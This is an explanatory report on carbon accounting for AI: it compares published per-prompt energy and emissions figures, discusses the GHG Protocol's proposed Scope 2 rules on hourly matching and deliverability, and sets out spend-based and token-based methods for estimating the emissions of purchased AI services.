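Mistral AI's 1.14 grams is about 35 times Google's published footprint, which is 0.033 grams before rounding. Using Google's location-based figure reduces the ratio to 12. However, Llopis-Garcia notes that Mistral's figure assumes a French grid, for which his dataset gives a factor of 53 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, the footprint of Google's prompt would be about 0.023 grams, with 0.013 from electricity and 0.010 from hardware. Mistral's figure would then be about 50 times Google's.

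Differences in boundary explain little of this. Mistral's assessment includes networks and users' devices, which Google leaves out, but AI Singapore puts networks at less than 1% of the total and devices at about 3%. Token counts don't explain it either. At 400 output tokens, Mistral's figure is still 4.7 to 8.3 times Llopis-Garcia's estimate for the largest models. His calculation even uses the world-average grid, which is about nine times as carbon-intensive as the French one.

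The remaining gap could come from a less efficient model, lightly used servers or a higher estimate for hardware. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if Mistral AI published the electricity used per reply and the share of emissions that comes from hardware.

### Which figures can be compared?

Differences in definition are the easiest to correct, as long as the study publishes the necessary inputs. A reader can replace a market-based factor with a location-based one, or remove hardware emissions from a total, without knowing more about the model. As published, Jegham and colleagues' carbon figure for GPT-4o is about 4.5 times Google's. The ratio falls to 1.8 when both figures count only electricity and use location-based emissions.

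Resolving differences in measurement requires better data. Elsworth and colleagues cite an estimate from EcoLogits, an online calculator, of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a reply of only 50 tokens, while Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt. A wider system boundary could not account for a gap that large, since Google's full serving energy is only 1.7 times its accelerator energy. According to Llopis-Garcia, EcoLogits has since switched to the ML.ENERGY leaderboard for its energy data, so its estimate for the same model can change over time.

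Once both kinds of difference are taken into account, the published pairs vary in how much they can show:

| Pair | Gap as published | Gap after corrections | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues with Google, energy | 1.3 times | 0.95 to 1.6 times | Roughly, but Google's query length is unknown |
| Jegham and colleagues with Oviedo and colleagues, energy | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | Yes, as a test of their assumptions about models and servers |
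| Jegham and colleagues with Google, carbon | 4.5 times | 1.8 times | Only after using the same emission-factor method and boundary |
| Mistral AI with Google, carbon | 35 times | About 50 times | Not as a measure of model efficiency |
| OpenAI with Google, energy | 1.4 times | Unknown | No |

OpenAI's figure is an average and Google's is a median. If Gemini's average were 1.8 times its median, as in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, its average prompt would use about 0.43 Wh, more than OpenAI's figure. That ratio may not apply to Gemini, but without knowing the actual ratio, we can't tell from the published figures which service uses less energy.

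Real differences between models are easier to see within a single study, where every model has the same boundary. Jegham and colleagues compare models on a long prompt of 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, each use more than 33 Wh, over 70 times as much as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

Even these rankings depend partly on assumptions about hardware. In tests by Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o mini produced tokens more slowly than the larger GPT-4o. They concluded that OpenAI was running the smaller model on older A100 GPUs, and used that hardware in their estimate. If they were right, part of the difference between the two models' footprints comes from the servers OpenAI chose and would change if OpenAI moved the smaller model to newer chips.

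## Does buying clean power cut emissions, and should the rules for claiming it change?

A company's market-based total falls whenever it buys enough eligible clean power, even if power stations burn as much fuel as before. In the earlier example, a company that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year cuts its total from 45,000 tonnes of CO2e to 4,500 with a purchase agreement for 60 GWh and certificates for 30 GWh. Actual emissions fall only if the purchase leads to clean generation that would not otherwise exist. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions using certificates that may not help to decarbonise the grid.

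### Do certificates and contracts lead to new power plants?

Suppose a wind farm earns $40 for each megawatt-hour of electricity and $2 for the certificate. If the farm is already running, the $2 raises its owner's profit without changing how much power it generates. If the farm is still being planned, the extra 5% of income could help get it built, but a bank will lend little against that income because certificate prices are hard to predict and buyers rarely commit far ahead.

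In *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014) modelled the finances of US wind projects with and without voluntary certificate sales. They found that income from the certificates was very unlikely to change whether developers built a project.

In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) examined how much 115 companies relied on such purchases. All had targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate climate goals. Together, the companies reported a 31% fall in Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019, but the fall was about 10% without counting the certificates. If the trend continued, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had promised would not happen in reality.

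The study shows how heavily companies relied on certificates, but its premise that certificates add no generation comes from earlier research. That premise is best supported where certificates are cheap and plentiful, and weaker where they are scarce enough to provide a significant share of a project's income.

Power purchase agreements are more likely to cause new construction, because a developer with a guaranteed long-term buyer can borrow more easily. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* accepts that long-term agreements have helped to finance new wind and solar farms. But a developer with a good site might have found another buyer, especially when demand is high, as it was in 2026. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* reports that data-centre companies' demand for projects was pushing up the price of agreements.

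### What power-system models find

A purchase agreement can pay for a new solar farm and still leave a region's emissions almost unchanged. Suppose developers would have built 1,000 megawatts of solar power in a region because it is the cheapest source there. If a data-centre company contracts for a new 100-megawatt solar farm, the extra supply lowers midday electricity prices, so other developers build only 900 megawatts. The region ends up with the same 1,000 megawatts it would have had without the contract.

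Researchers study this effect with capacity expansion models, which simulate the power plants that investors would build and how grid operators would run them. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University used such a model to compare buyers who matched their consumption with clean power over a year, buyers who matched it hour by hour, and buyers who tried to avoid as many emissions as their consumption caused.

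Yearly matching and emissions matching had little long-run effect on emissions, largely because the purchases displaced clean power plants that the market would have built anyway. Hourly matching cost more but did cut emissions, because buyers had to pay for clean power at night and in calm weather, when the market would otherwise have supplied much less of it.

Riepin and Brown (2022), at the Technical University of Berlin, found in *System-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free electricity procurement in Europe* that wind, solar and batteries could match 90% to 95% of a buyer's consumption hour by hour for only slightly more than the cost of full yearly matching. Covering the last few per cent was expensive unless the buyer could use long-duration storage or a steady clean source such as advanced geothermal power.

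A Canadian buyers' group reports much higher costs in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026). It estimates that hourly matching could raise the cost of purchase agreements by 98% to 139%, depending on the sector. It also reports that yearly matching already covers 40% of hours and that each further increase in coverage costs more. The group's estimate is easier to reconcile with the lower one if it is for covering every hour. The group also has an interest in keeping its members' costs down.

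Google, the best-known corporate advocate of hourly matching, funded the Berlin study and earlier Princeton research. Both teams used open-source models, so critics can rerun them with different assumptions. The most important assumption is how developers respond to a company's purchase. In regions where wind and solar power are not yet competitive, a yearly contract may add generation that developers would not otherwise have built. In its review of the research, GHG Protocol therefore accepts that yearly matching can be effective, and cheaper than hourly matching, in some contexts.

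Another uncertainty is how many companies would stop buying clean power if the rules became stricter. If each megawatt-hour bought under yearly matching avoids 0.05 tonnes of emissions and each hourly-matched one avoids 0.3 tonnes, an hourly rule would cut emissions further unless purchases fell by more than five-sixths. If yearly matching avoids 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a fall of one-third would cancel the benefit. Much of the dispute over the rules is about how much yearly matching avoids and how far purchases would fall.

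### What the October 2025 draft would change

GHG Protocol's proposed revision, published in *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025), would keep both the location-based and market-based methods but tighten the conditions for using certificates and contracts in the market-based method. The Independent Standards Board approved the draft for consultation by ten votes to one (GHG Protocol newsletter, 2025).

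In practice, the current rules allow matching by the year. Under the draft, clean power would count only in the hour in which the plant generated it:

covered electricity = sum over all hours of the smaller of (electricity used, clean power bought)

A data centre that uses 100 GWh a year at a constant rate needs 11.4 MWh every hour. If its wind farm generates 25 MWh in a windy hour, the company can count 11.4 MWh of that. The other 13.6 MWh cannot cover a calm hour later in the week unless a battery stores it.

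Companies without hourly meter readings could estimate their hourly consumption from a load profile, a standard pattern of use over the day. The simplest profile spreads the yearly total evenly over all hours. That would suit many data centres better than offices or shops, because data centres run day and night.

Clean power would also have to be deliverable, meaning it comes from a region whose grid could plausibly carry it to the company's site. The draft would set fixed regions, so a data centre in Virginia could no longer claim wind power from Texas. Fixed regions are a simplification, because transmission limits change from hour to hour. Hourly matching is also a simplification, because grid operators adjust generation every few minutes.

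For hours without eligible clean power, the company would use the residual mix. Where no residual mix exists, it would have to use a factor for fossil-fuel power alone instead of the grid average. Companies in many countries would therefore report much higher emissions until somebody published a residual mix.

The draft also restricts claims on electricity from plants that all customers pay for through regulated tariffs or public funding, such as some nuclear and hydroelectric stations. Each customer would receive a proportional share of this "standard supply service". If such plants supplied 20% of a region's electricity, the company using 100 GWh could claim 20 GWh of this electricity but could not buy another customer's share.

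Smaller organisations could continue with monthly or yearly matching. GHG Protocol was considering thresholds based on company size, electricity use in each grid region, or both. It expected the thresholds to exempt most companies that report through CDP while leaving the vast majority of electricity demand subject to hourly matching. A legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts, but the draft left its terms open for comment.

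These choices greatly change the result for the 100 GWh example. Suppose only 45 GWh of the 60 GWh from the purchase agreement coincide with the data centre's consumption, and the certificates come from a grid that cannot deliver to it. The example keeps the residual mix at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour and leaves out any standard supply service:

| Rule | Covered (GWh) | Uncovered (GWh) | Factor (g/kWh) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
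|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 90 | 10 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Hourly matching and deliverability | 45 | 55 | 450 | 24,750 |
| The same, with the purchase agreement protected | 60 | 40 | 450 | 18,000 |
| Hourly matching and deliverability, no residual mix | 45 | 55 | 800 | 44,000 |

The undeliverable certificates account for 13,500 tonnes of the rise from 4,500 to 24,750 tonnes, and the poorly timed wind power for 6,750. The protected case assumes that the legacy clause would let the company keep matching its agreement annually. The last row assumes that fossil-fuel plants generate half of the grid's electricity and emit an average of 800 grams per kilowatt-hour. The company would then report more than its location-based total of 40,000 tonnes, even though the clean power it buys matches nearly half of its consumption hour by hour.

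The change could be larger still for companies whose market-based totals are now close to zero. If deliverable clean power had covered three-quarters of Meta's electricity use in every region in 2024, and the remaining quarter were counted using the same emission factors as its location-based total, Meta would have reported about 1.5 million tonnes instead of about 1,000. Its actual hourly coverage could be higher or lower.

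### The case for hourly matching

Supporters of hourly matching often use the example of solar power at night. A data centre might use 10 megawatt-hours every hour, while its solar farm generates 20 megawatt-hours an hour for half the day and nothing for the rest. The data centre would count as 100% solar-powered under yearly matching but only 50% under hourly matching. To raise the hourly figure, the company would have to add storage, buy clean power at night or use less electricity then. A grid with little fossil-fuel power will need these same measures.

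Batteries show the difference between yearly and hourly matching. Suppose a battery takes in 100 megawatt-hours of midday solar power, loses 15 and supplies 85 in the evening. Under yearly matching, the buyer could have claimed all 100 without the battery, so storage only adds losses. Hourly matching rewards the buyer for moving 85 megawatt-hours to a time when clean power is scarce.

Claims like this depend on certificates that record the hour of generation. Google Cloud describes a pilot in the Midwestern United States with M-RETS, a non-profit certificate registry, that let a company buy the certificate for a single hour of a wind farm's output. Google has since extended the idea to storage by sponsoring a US battery pilot, which used hourly certificates to track surplus energy shifted to hours with more fossil-fuel generation (Bonner, 2026, *Google-backed pilot demonstrates hourly carbon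 accounting for US BESS using granular certificates*). In November 2026, Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) presented the company's expansion of these certificates as a way to track clean energy by the hour and support a more reliable grid.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also backs hourly matching and deliverability. A report by Britain's system operator, NESO, found that hourly matching could make clean-power claims more credible and encourage storage. Supporters pointed out in the consultation that US and European rules for clean hydrogen already use the principle.

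Those hydrogen rules also broadly require new clean generation, whereas the GHG Protocol's draft does not. Under the draft, a company could report zero Scope 2 emissions by covering all its hours with power from an old nuclear plant outside the standard supply service. If the plant would have kept running anyway, total emissions would not change, because the plant's previous customers would need electricity from somewhere else. The Princeton results depend on purchases from new plants, so they do not show that the draft would achieve the same reductions.

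Opponents also question whether hourly matching makes inventories more accurate, pointing out that an hourly certificate, like a yearly one, is only a contractual claim. But some contractual claims are more plausible than others. A solar farm could have helped supply the grid serving a nearby data centre at noon, but without storage it could not have done so at midnight.

### The case for keeping yearly matching

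Apple, Amazon and the energy-management company Schneider Electric joined a statement urging GHG Protocol to make the new requirements optional. In *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*, Schneider's John Powers argues that the draft does not account for the value of combining demand from a wide area to support one new project.

Suppose a retailer uses 10 GWh a year on each of ten separate grids, enough in total to support a wind farm that generates 100 GWh a year. Today the retailer can count all of that power if the ten grids belong to the same market. Under the deliverability rule, it could count at most the 10 GWh it uses on the wind farm's own grid. It might then buy cheap local certificates instead of signing a contract with the wind farm, even though the contract would do more to get a new plant built.

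Nine members of the GHG Protocol's working group made a similar proposal in *Require Annual Matching and “Reasonable Geographic Links* (2025). They would require yearly matching within reasonable market boundaries and allow, but not recommend, hourly matching and narrower regions. Companies with good data could then go further, and companies in countries where utilities do not provide hourly readings or registries cannot issue hourly certificates could still take part.

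Companies will tend to choose an optional rule when it improves their figures, so two data centres with identical consumption and contracts could report 4,500 and 24,750 tonnes, and both would be correct. Requiring companies to disclose their hourly coverage, without changing how they calculate the total, would partly address this problem by showing readers how much of the claimed clean power matched the company's consumption hour by hour.

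The argument about participation is harder to judge. Powers told Trellis that fewer companies had signed wind and solar agreements in 2026, partly because prices were high and partly because companies wanted clarity about the accounting rules. That supports the claim that companies respond to the rules, but it does not show how many would leave the market once the rules were settled. Large technology companies that need power for new data centres may also respond differently from a retailer for which a purchase agreement is optional.

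### Counting avoided emissions instead

Another proposal replaces matching with consequential accounting, based on marginal factors. The Emissions First Partnership, whose members include Amazon and Meta, supports this approach, as does WattTime, a non-profit that produces marginal emissions data. In its simplest form:

net effect = electricity used × marginal factor where it is used − clean power bought × marginal factor where it is generated

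If the data centre uses 100 GWh on a grid with a marginal factor of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its demand adds 40,000 tonnes. The company could pay for a wind farm that generates 60 GWh on one of two other grids:

| Wind farm's location | Marginal factor (g/kWh) | Emissions avoided (tonnes) | Net effect (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-heavy grid | 800 | 48,000 | −8,000 |
| Grid with a lot of clean power | 150 | 9,000 | 31,000 |

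Under hourly matching with deliverability, the company gets no credit for either wind farm, because neither can supply the data centre. Under yearly matching, it gets the same credit for each if both are in the same market as the data centre. Only the consequential method shows that the first wind farm avoids more than five times as many emissions as the second. Gavin McCormick, WattTime's co-founder, told Trellis that the debate had overlooked this "cheap but more impactful" option.

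The calculation assumes that the company's purchase caused the wind farm to be built. If another buyer would have paid for it, the purchase avoided no emissions, and a more precise marginal factor would not fix the error. This is why the Princeton study found little long-run benefit from matching emissions. A consequential rule would need a strict test of whether a project is new and would not be built without the buyer, which would be hard to audit.

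GHG Protocol has kept consequential figures separate from company inventories during the revision. In July 2025, the board declined to send a proposal for routine marginal reporting to consultation as part of Scope 2 and moved it to a working group on "actions and market instruments", according to the *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026). A separate consultation covered how to calculate avoided emissions in the electricity sector.

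This solution keeps Scope 2 from falling below zero, but gives companies less reason to invest in the coal-heavy grid. Because investors, customers and target-setting bodies look mainly at inventory totals, a separate impact statement would need comparable rules and some recognition in its own right to influence what companies buy.

### Who writes the rules, and who pays?

Several participants in the dispute also help draft the rules through GHG Protocol's Scope 2 working group, which has about 45 members. The attendance list in GHG Protocol (2024) includes Google's Devon Swezey, WattTime's Henry Richardson and Wilson Ricks, a co-author of the Princeton study. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting Minutes* (2025) list Microsoft and Matthew Brander, a co-author of the 2022 study of certificates. They also list Constellation, a large owner of US nuclear plants, which could sell more round-the-clock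 power under an hourly rule, and Flexidao, which sells software for tracking clean energy by the hour.

A standard-setter benefits from members with direct experience, but many of these companies and researchers would gain or lose from the result. The Bezos Earth Fund, created by Amazon's founder, has funded GHG Protocol, yet the 2025 draft contained requirements that Amazon opposed. Google's charitable arm has funded WattTime, whose preferred method competes with the hourly matching that Google supports.

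In October 2026, a coalition of civil-society groups published principles for bodies that set corporate standards, calling for balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. WRI (2026), one of GHG Protocol's two founders, welcomed the principles. Stone reported in *'No longer fit for purpose'* that a group of 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets had asked GHG Protocol to update the Scope 2 rules. In September 2025, US state attorneys general wrote to technology companies about their use of certificates. Clean Air Task Force (2026) cites that letter in its own appeal to GHG Protocol.

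### What the consultation found

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The corrected August edition of GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the results for hourly matching, which 909 respondents rated from 1 to 5:

| Group | Respondents | In favour (4–5) | Neutral (3) | Little or no support (1–2) |
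|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Academia and research | 31 | 48% | 6% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 7% | 70% |

Companies made up nearly half of the respondents and lowered the overall figure, but even without them, only about a third were in favour. Support was 30% in Europe, 16% in North America and 15% in Eastern Asia. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not represent all users of the standard. The figures also do not weight companies by electricity use, so a company with one small office counts as much as one that runs a hundred data centres. There are commercial interests on both sides, since companies would pay for hourly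 reporting and software providers would sell the tools for it.

Among opponents, 87% feared that a mandatory rule would discourage purchases of clean power, 86% objected to the administrative burden, and 71% said hourly matching would not make inventories meaningfully more accurate. Among supporters, 96% thought hourly matching would better reflect how grids work.

Some other parts of the draft had more support. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports broad support for exempting most organisations from hourly matching and for a clause protecting existing contracts. Support for deliverability was low overall, but more non-profits, academics, consultants and government institutions favoured it than opposed it. Many respondents supported the new residual-mix definition and the fossil-fuel default, although some worried about how much their reported emissions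 would change.

The exemptions could weaken the rule's effect on the grid and still leave the rule too complicated for many buyers. GHG Protocol acknowledges that its compromise may satisfy neither side. The board responded by considering separate measures for the two aims.

### Two market-based totals?

At its July 2026 meeting, the board discussed two explanations of how buying clean power could cut emissions. Under the "three pillars" theory, purchases should match consumption in time and place and come from new generation. Under the "market expansion" theory, yearly matching over wide areas attracts more buyers and therefore more money. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) reports that a supermajority in a poll supported, in principle, developing two market-based measures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims.

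A company might then report its location-based emissions, a strict market-based figure and a looser one. In the 100 GWh example, these could be 40,000, 24,750 and 4,500 tonnes, if the wind farm also counted as new under the strict measure. Readers could see how far the company's claims depended on timing and location, but companies would still prefer to advertise the lowest figure, so it matters which claims each measure permits. The board has not yet decided whether to require both market-based figures, only the strict one, or neither.

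As reported at the same meeting, respondents to a separate request for information broadly supported a market-based emissions statement and a statement of a company's impact on emissions. With an impact statement, companies could formally report consequential figures without subtracting them from Scope 2. The proposed combined Corporate Standard would put the general rules and physical inventory in one part and actions and market instruments in another.

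SBTi has moved faster than GHG Protocol. Minutes from SBTi's expert group record strong opposition to hourly matching and a proposal to recognize companies that do it rather than require it (SBTi). SBTi's new corporate net-zero standard makes hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. Major energy users will still have to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation by the hour, Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*. Companies with SBTi targets may therefore publish hourly coverage before GHG Protocol decides whether it should affect their emissions totals.

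GHG Protocol's working group was due to resume work on a compromise in September 2026. By 19 November, GHG Protocol had not opened a new consultation on Scope 2 or chosen between the proposed measures. The public draft due in the second quarter of 2027 will include Scope 2.

The revised Scope 2 rules are now due in late 2028, as part of the combined text with ISO 14064-1. In October 2025, GHG Protocol expected to publish them in late 2027, and in July, Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) still gave 2027 as the date. Companies would have a transition period after publication, so yearly matching could remain in use into the 2030s. Many purchase agreements signed today will still be running then, and their value under the new rules will depend on the legacy clause.

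## How does a company count the AI services it buys?

An insurer that pays for a chatbot does not buy the electricity that runs it, so the Scope 2 rules do not cover its use of AI. The insurer has to estimate its share of other companies' emissions, often from little more than an invoice. Several organisations published methods for this in 2026, but the methods can give results that differ more than tenfold for the same purchase.

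### What Category 1 includes

AI is a purchased service for the customer, so its emissions belong in Scope 3, Category 1, whether the company pays by the token for an API (a connection through which its own software calls a model), buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff or gets AI features inside other software. Llopis-Garcia explains that the customer neither owns nor leases the servers, so they are not its capital goods (Category 2) or its leased assets (Category 8). A company that runs an open model on its own servers instead reports the electricity under Scope 2 and the manufacture of the servers under Scope 3, Category 2.

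The minimum boundary for Category 1 is "cradle-to-gate", which means all emissions from raw material extraction until the customer receives the service. For AI, this includes emissions from generating electricity for servers and cooling and from supplying fuel to the power stations, plus a share of the emissions from making the servers and building the data centre. An estimate that covers only electricity therefore does not meet the minimum. The main methods also count a share of training emissions, although they present it differently.

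Llopis-Garcia leaves out any source smaller than 1% of the emissions from serving a mid-sized model. Building construction is just large enough to include, at 1.3%. Data storage, the networks outside the data centre and the disposal of old servers are left out, and together they add less than 1%.

Customers' estimates may not add up to the supplier's total. No AI company publishes a breakdown of its reported emissions by customer, so a customer should not present its estimate as the supplier's figure.

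### Estimating from money spent

The simplest method needs only the invoice:

emissions = money spent × average emissions per dollar in the supplier's industry

The industry average comes from an economic model that traces purchases between industries and each industry's emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a method developed mainly at the carbon-accounting company Watershed, uses 0.134 kilograms of CO2e per dollar for data processing and hosting. In its example, a small financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model would report 13.4 tonnes.

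The average covers web hosting and databases as well as AI, and it ties estimated emissions to price. If the financial company negotiated a 20% discount, its estimate would fall to 10.7 tonnes with no change in its use of AI. If it moved the same work to a model that used half the electricity but cost the same, the estimate would not change.

Llopis-Garcia found that spending-based figures were 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimates for the same purchases. The low end is GPT-4o mini on the world-average grid, and the high end is the more expensive GPT-4o on the grid in Virginia. These ratios use spending adjusted for inflation, because his industry average is in 2019 prices. Without the adjustment, they are 2.0 to 15.1. On Sweden's grid, the adjusted ratios rise to between 10.7 and 46.7, because cleaner electricity lowers the physical estimate but not the price.

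The ratios show how far a company's reported emissions could fall when it changes method. They do not measure the error in the spending-based figure, because that figure also covers the supplier's offices and other overheads. The financial company would cut its figure by more than half by counting tokens instead of dollars, and should describe that as a change of method rather than a reduction in emissions. It must also remove the AI invoices from its general spending-based estimate, or it will count the same emissions twice.

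For AI built into other software, spending may be the only data available. In another of Llopis-Garcia's examples, a firm pays €8,000 a year for Notion, a workplace app that includes AI features. The spending-based estimate of 769 kilograms covers the whole subscription. Because Notion doesn't price the AI separately, he advises against labelling any of this as AI emissions.

### Estimating from tokens

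Companies that use an API can usually see how many tokens they have sent and received. Input tokens are the text the model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Output takes more energy per token because the model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time. With tokens counted in millions, the formula in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* is:

electricity (kWh) = (input tokens × input energy + output tokens × output energy) × PUE

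emissions (kg) = electricity × grid emission factor + all tokens × hardware factor

training emissions (kg) = all tokens × training factor

The paper gives one set of default values for large cloud providers and another for unknown providers:

| Value | Large cloud provider | Unknown provider |
|---|---|---|
| Input energy (kWh per million tokens) | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Output energy (kWh per million tokens) | 0.96 | 2.1 |
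| PUE | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Grid emission factor (kg per kWh) | Regional average | 0.341 |
| Hardware (kg per million tokens) | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Training (kg per million tokens) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The financial company spent $100,000 on 17,600 million tokens, of which 13,200 million were input and 4,400 million output. Processing them takes 8,448 kWh before the PUE is applied. The example uses a PUE of 1.45 instead of the default of 1.10, which brings the total to 12,250 kWh. At 0.282 kilograms per kWh for the eastern United States, the electricity accounts for 3.5 tonnes. Hardware adds 0.3 tonnes and training 1.8, for a total of about 5.5. The published total is 5.4 tonnes, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

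The paper also gives a market-based total of 3.7 tonnes, calculated by assuming that clean-power purchases cover half of the provider's electricity and so halve the emission factor.

A customer that could not identify the provider would instead use the defaults in the right-hand column, which give about 19 tonnes for the same tokens, including 8.8 for training. That is more than the spending-based estimate, so counting tokens does not always lower the result.

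### Does the formula count cooling twice?

The energy defaults come from Google's estimate of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, which includes building overhead, and assume a prompt of about 500 tokens. At the default values, a prompt with 375 input and 125 output tokens uses exactly 0.24 Wh. The defaults therefore include Google's overhead, although the paper labels them as values before PUE. Multiplying them by a PUE counts that overhead twice, as Llopis-Garcia also points out.

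The double counting raises the electricity estimate by only 9%, because Google's PUE is 1.09. To correct it, a company can divide the energy defaults by 1.09 before applying the PUE of the data centre it uses. In the example, this lowers the total from 5.5 to 5.2 tonnes.

The choice of 1.45 for the PUE has a larger effect. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes it as the US average, but Llopis-Garcia says it is the top of a range projected by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A large cloud provider would probably have a lower PUE. If the provider's data centres were as efficient as Google's, the 8,448 kWh would need no further adjustment and the total would be 4.4 tonnes.

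### What happens to the example with supplier data?

The most detailed method uses figures from the supplier for the customer's own use. No major AI company provides these yet, so the example substitutes Google's figures for Gemini:

| Data used | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Money spent | 13.4 |
| Total tokens and the national grid average | 9.1 |
| Input and output tokens and the regional grid average | 5.4 |
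| The same, with half of the electricity covered by clean-power purchases | 3.7 |
| Google's figures, location-based | 4.5 |
| Google's figures, market-based | 3.2 |

The results fall as the data become more detailed, largely because of the inputs the paper chose. The 9.1-tonne estimate uses 0.80 kWh per million tokens for input and output alike. The separate defaults for input and output average 0.48 kWh for this customer. That change accounts for most of the fall to 5.4 tonnes, and the cleaner regional grid for the rest.

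The supplier-based results are also less independent of the token-based ones than they look. The paper does not show the full calculation, but applying a PUE of 1.10 and an emission factor of 125 grams per kWh to the same 8,448 kWh, then adding the default hardware and training emissions, reproduces the 3.2 tonnes. The same approach gives 4.7 tonnes for the location-based figure, close to the published 4.5. If the results were calculated this way, the two methods differ only in their PUE and emission factor.

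The 125 grams per kWh comes from dividing Google's 0.03 grams per prompt by 0.24 Wh. But the 0.03 grams already includes hardware emissions, and Google's actual market-based factor is 94 grams per kWh. Adding hardware again would count about 0.3 tonnes twice.

### When the bill shows messages instead of tokens

Many companies mostly use AI through subscriptions to chatbots and coding assistants, which often report messages, credits or active users instead of tokens. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that customers without token data start with what they spend. Llopis-Garcia instead converts messages into tokens. By default, he counts a chat exchange as 928 input and 282 output tokens, and he assumes that an active user sends 30 messages a month. The input is long because the software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message.

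He applies these values to a hypothetical firm with 50 users of ChatGPT Enterprise, who together send 18,000 messages a year. He assumes that 5% of the messages use a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long hidden text before it answers, and that each of these produces 25 times the usual output. The firm's total is then 27.8 million tokens and 3.1 kilograms of CO2e.

Reasoning is the least certain part of this estimate. The 5% share comes from conversations with Claude in early 2025, before chatbots commonly switched to reasoning by default, and the factor of 25 is his assumption. If 24% of messages used reasoning, the estimate would rise to 7.5 kilograms. Even then, the emissions would be tiny for a firm of this kind, and collecting better data might not be worth the effort.

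### Why two token-based methods disagree

Llopis-Garcia's own token-based method starts from measurements of open models in the ML.ENERGY benchmark. It first converts a customer's tokens into "effective" tokens, which reflect how much energy each type takes:

effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier request. The provider stores the intermediate results and reuses them, which avoids most of the computing. The division by 1.339 is needed because the benchmark's energy per output token already includes the energy for reading a typical prompt.

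The company then multiplies the effective tokens by a factor for the model's size and the region, and adds a smaller amount for training. The factor for a mid-sized model on the world-average grid is 0.119 kilograms per million effective tokens. For closed models of unknown size, the method bases the size class on the supplier's product range and prices. Models with names such as "mini" and "flash" count as small, and those with names such as "opus" and "ultra" count as the largest.

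By this method, the financial company's 17.6 billion tokens account for about 0.5 tonnes if its model is mid-sized, or 2.0 tonnes if it is in the largest class. The Watershed paper's token-based estimate was 5.4 tonnes.

Llopis-Garcia compared the two methods' electricity estimates for a short chat exchange and for one coding agent request with 84,600 input and 400 output tokens. The first row uses Watershed's defaults for a large cloud provider, and the other rows use his factors.

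| Model | Short chat (Wh) | Coding request (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, Watershed's defaults | 0.62 | 30.2 |
| Small | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Mid-sized | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Largest class | 0.37 | 4.28 |

For a mid-sized model, the results differ 6.3-fold for the chat and 26.3-fold for the coding request.

Google's measurement helps explain the gap for the chat. If Google's median prompt had as many tokens as this chat, the correct figure for Gemini would be 0.24 Wh. Watershed's defaults give 2.6 times as much, mainly because they divide Google's energy among only 500 tokens. The mid-sized estimate is lower than Google's figure by a factor of 2.4, partly because Llopis-Garcia assumes the most efficient server settings that still respond quickly. If Google's median prompt instead had about 500 tokens, Watershed's energy per token would be nearly right for Gemini, and the mid-sized factor would be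 too low.

Cached input explains why the gap is so much wider for coding. The agent sends the whole session again with each request, so 91% of its input comes from the cache. Watershed's defaults apply the full input rate to cached tokens. If Llopis-Garcia did the same, his estimate for a mid-sized model would be about 4.5 Wh instead of 1.15, and the gap would narrow to 6.7-fold, almost the same as for the chat. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that cached input uses less energy and allows a separate rate for it, but gives no default.

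Nobody has published a measurement of the energy needed to reuse a cached token. Llopis-Garcia chose 0.05 from a range of 0.02 to 0.10. The lower end of that range is based on what providers charge for cached tokens. At 0.10, the gap for coding would be about 17-fold. Both methods also use a constant energy per token, which could make estimates for coding agents too low, because each output token takes more energy when the context is longer.

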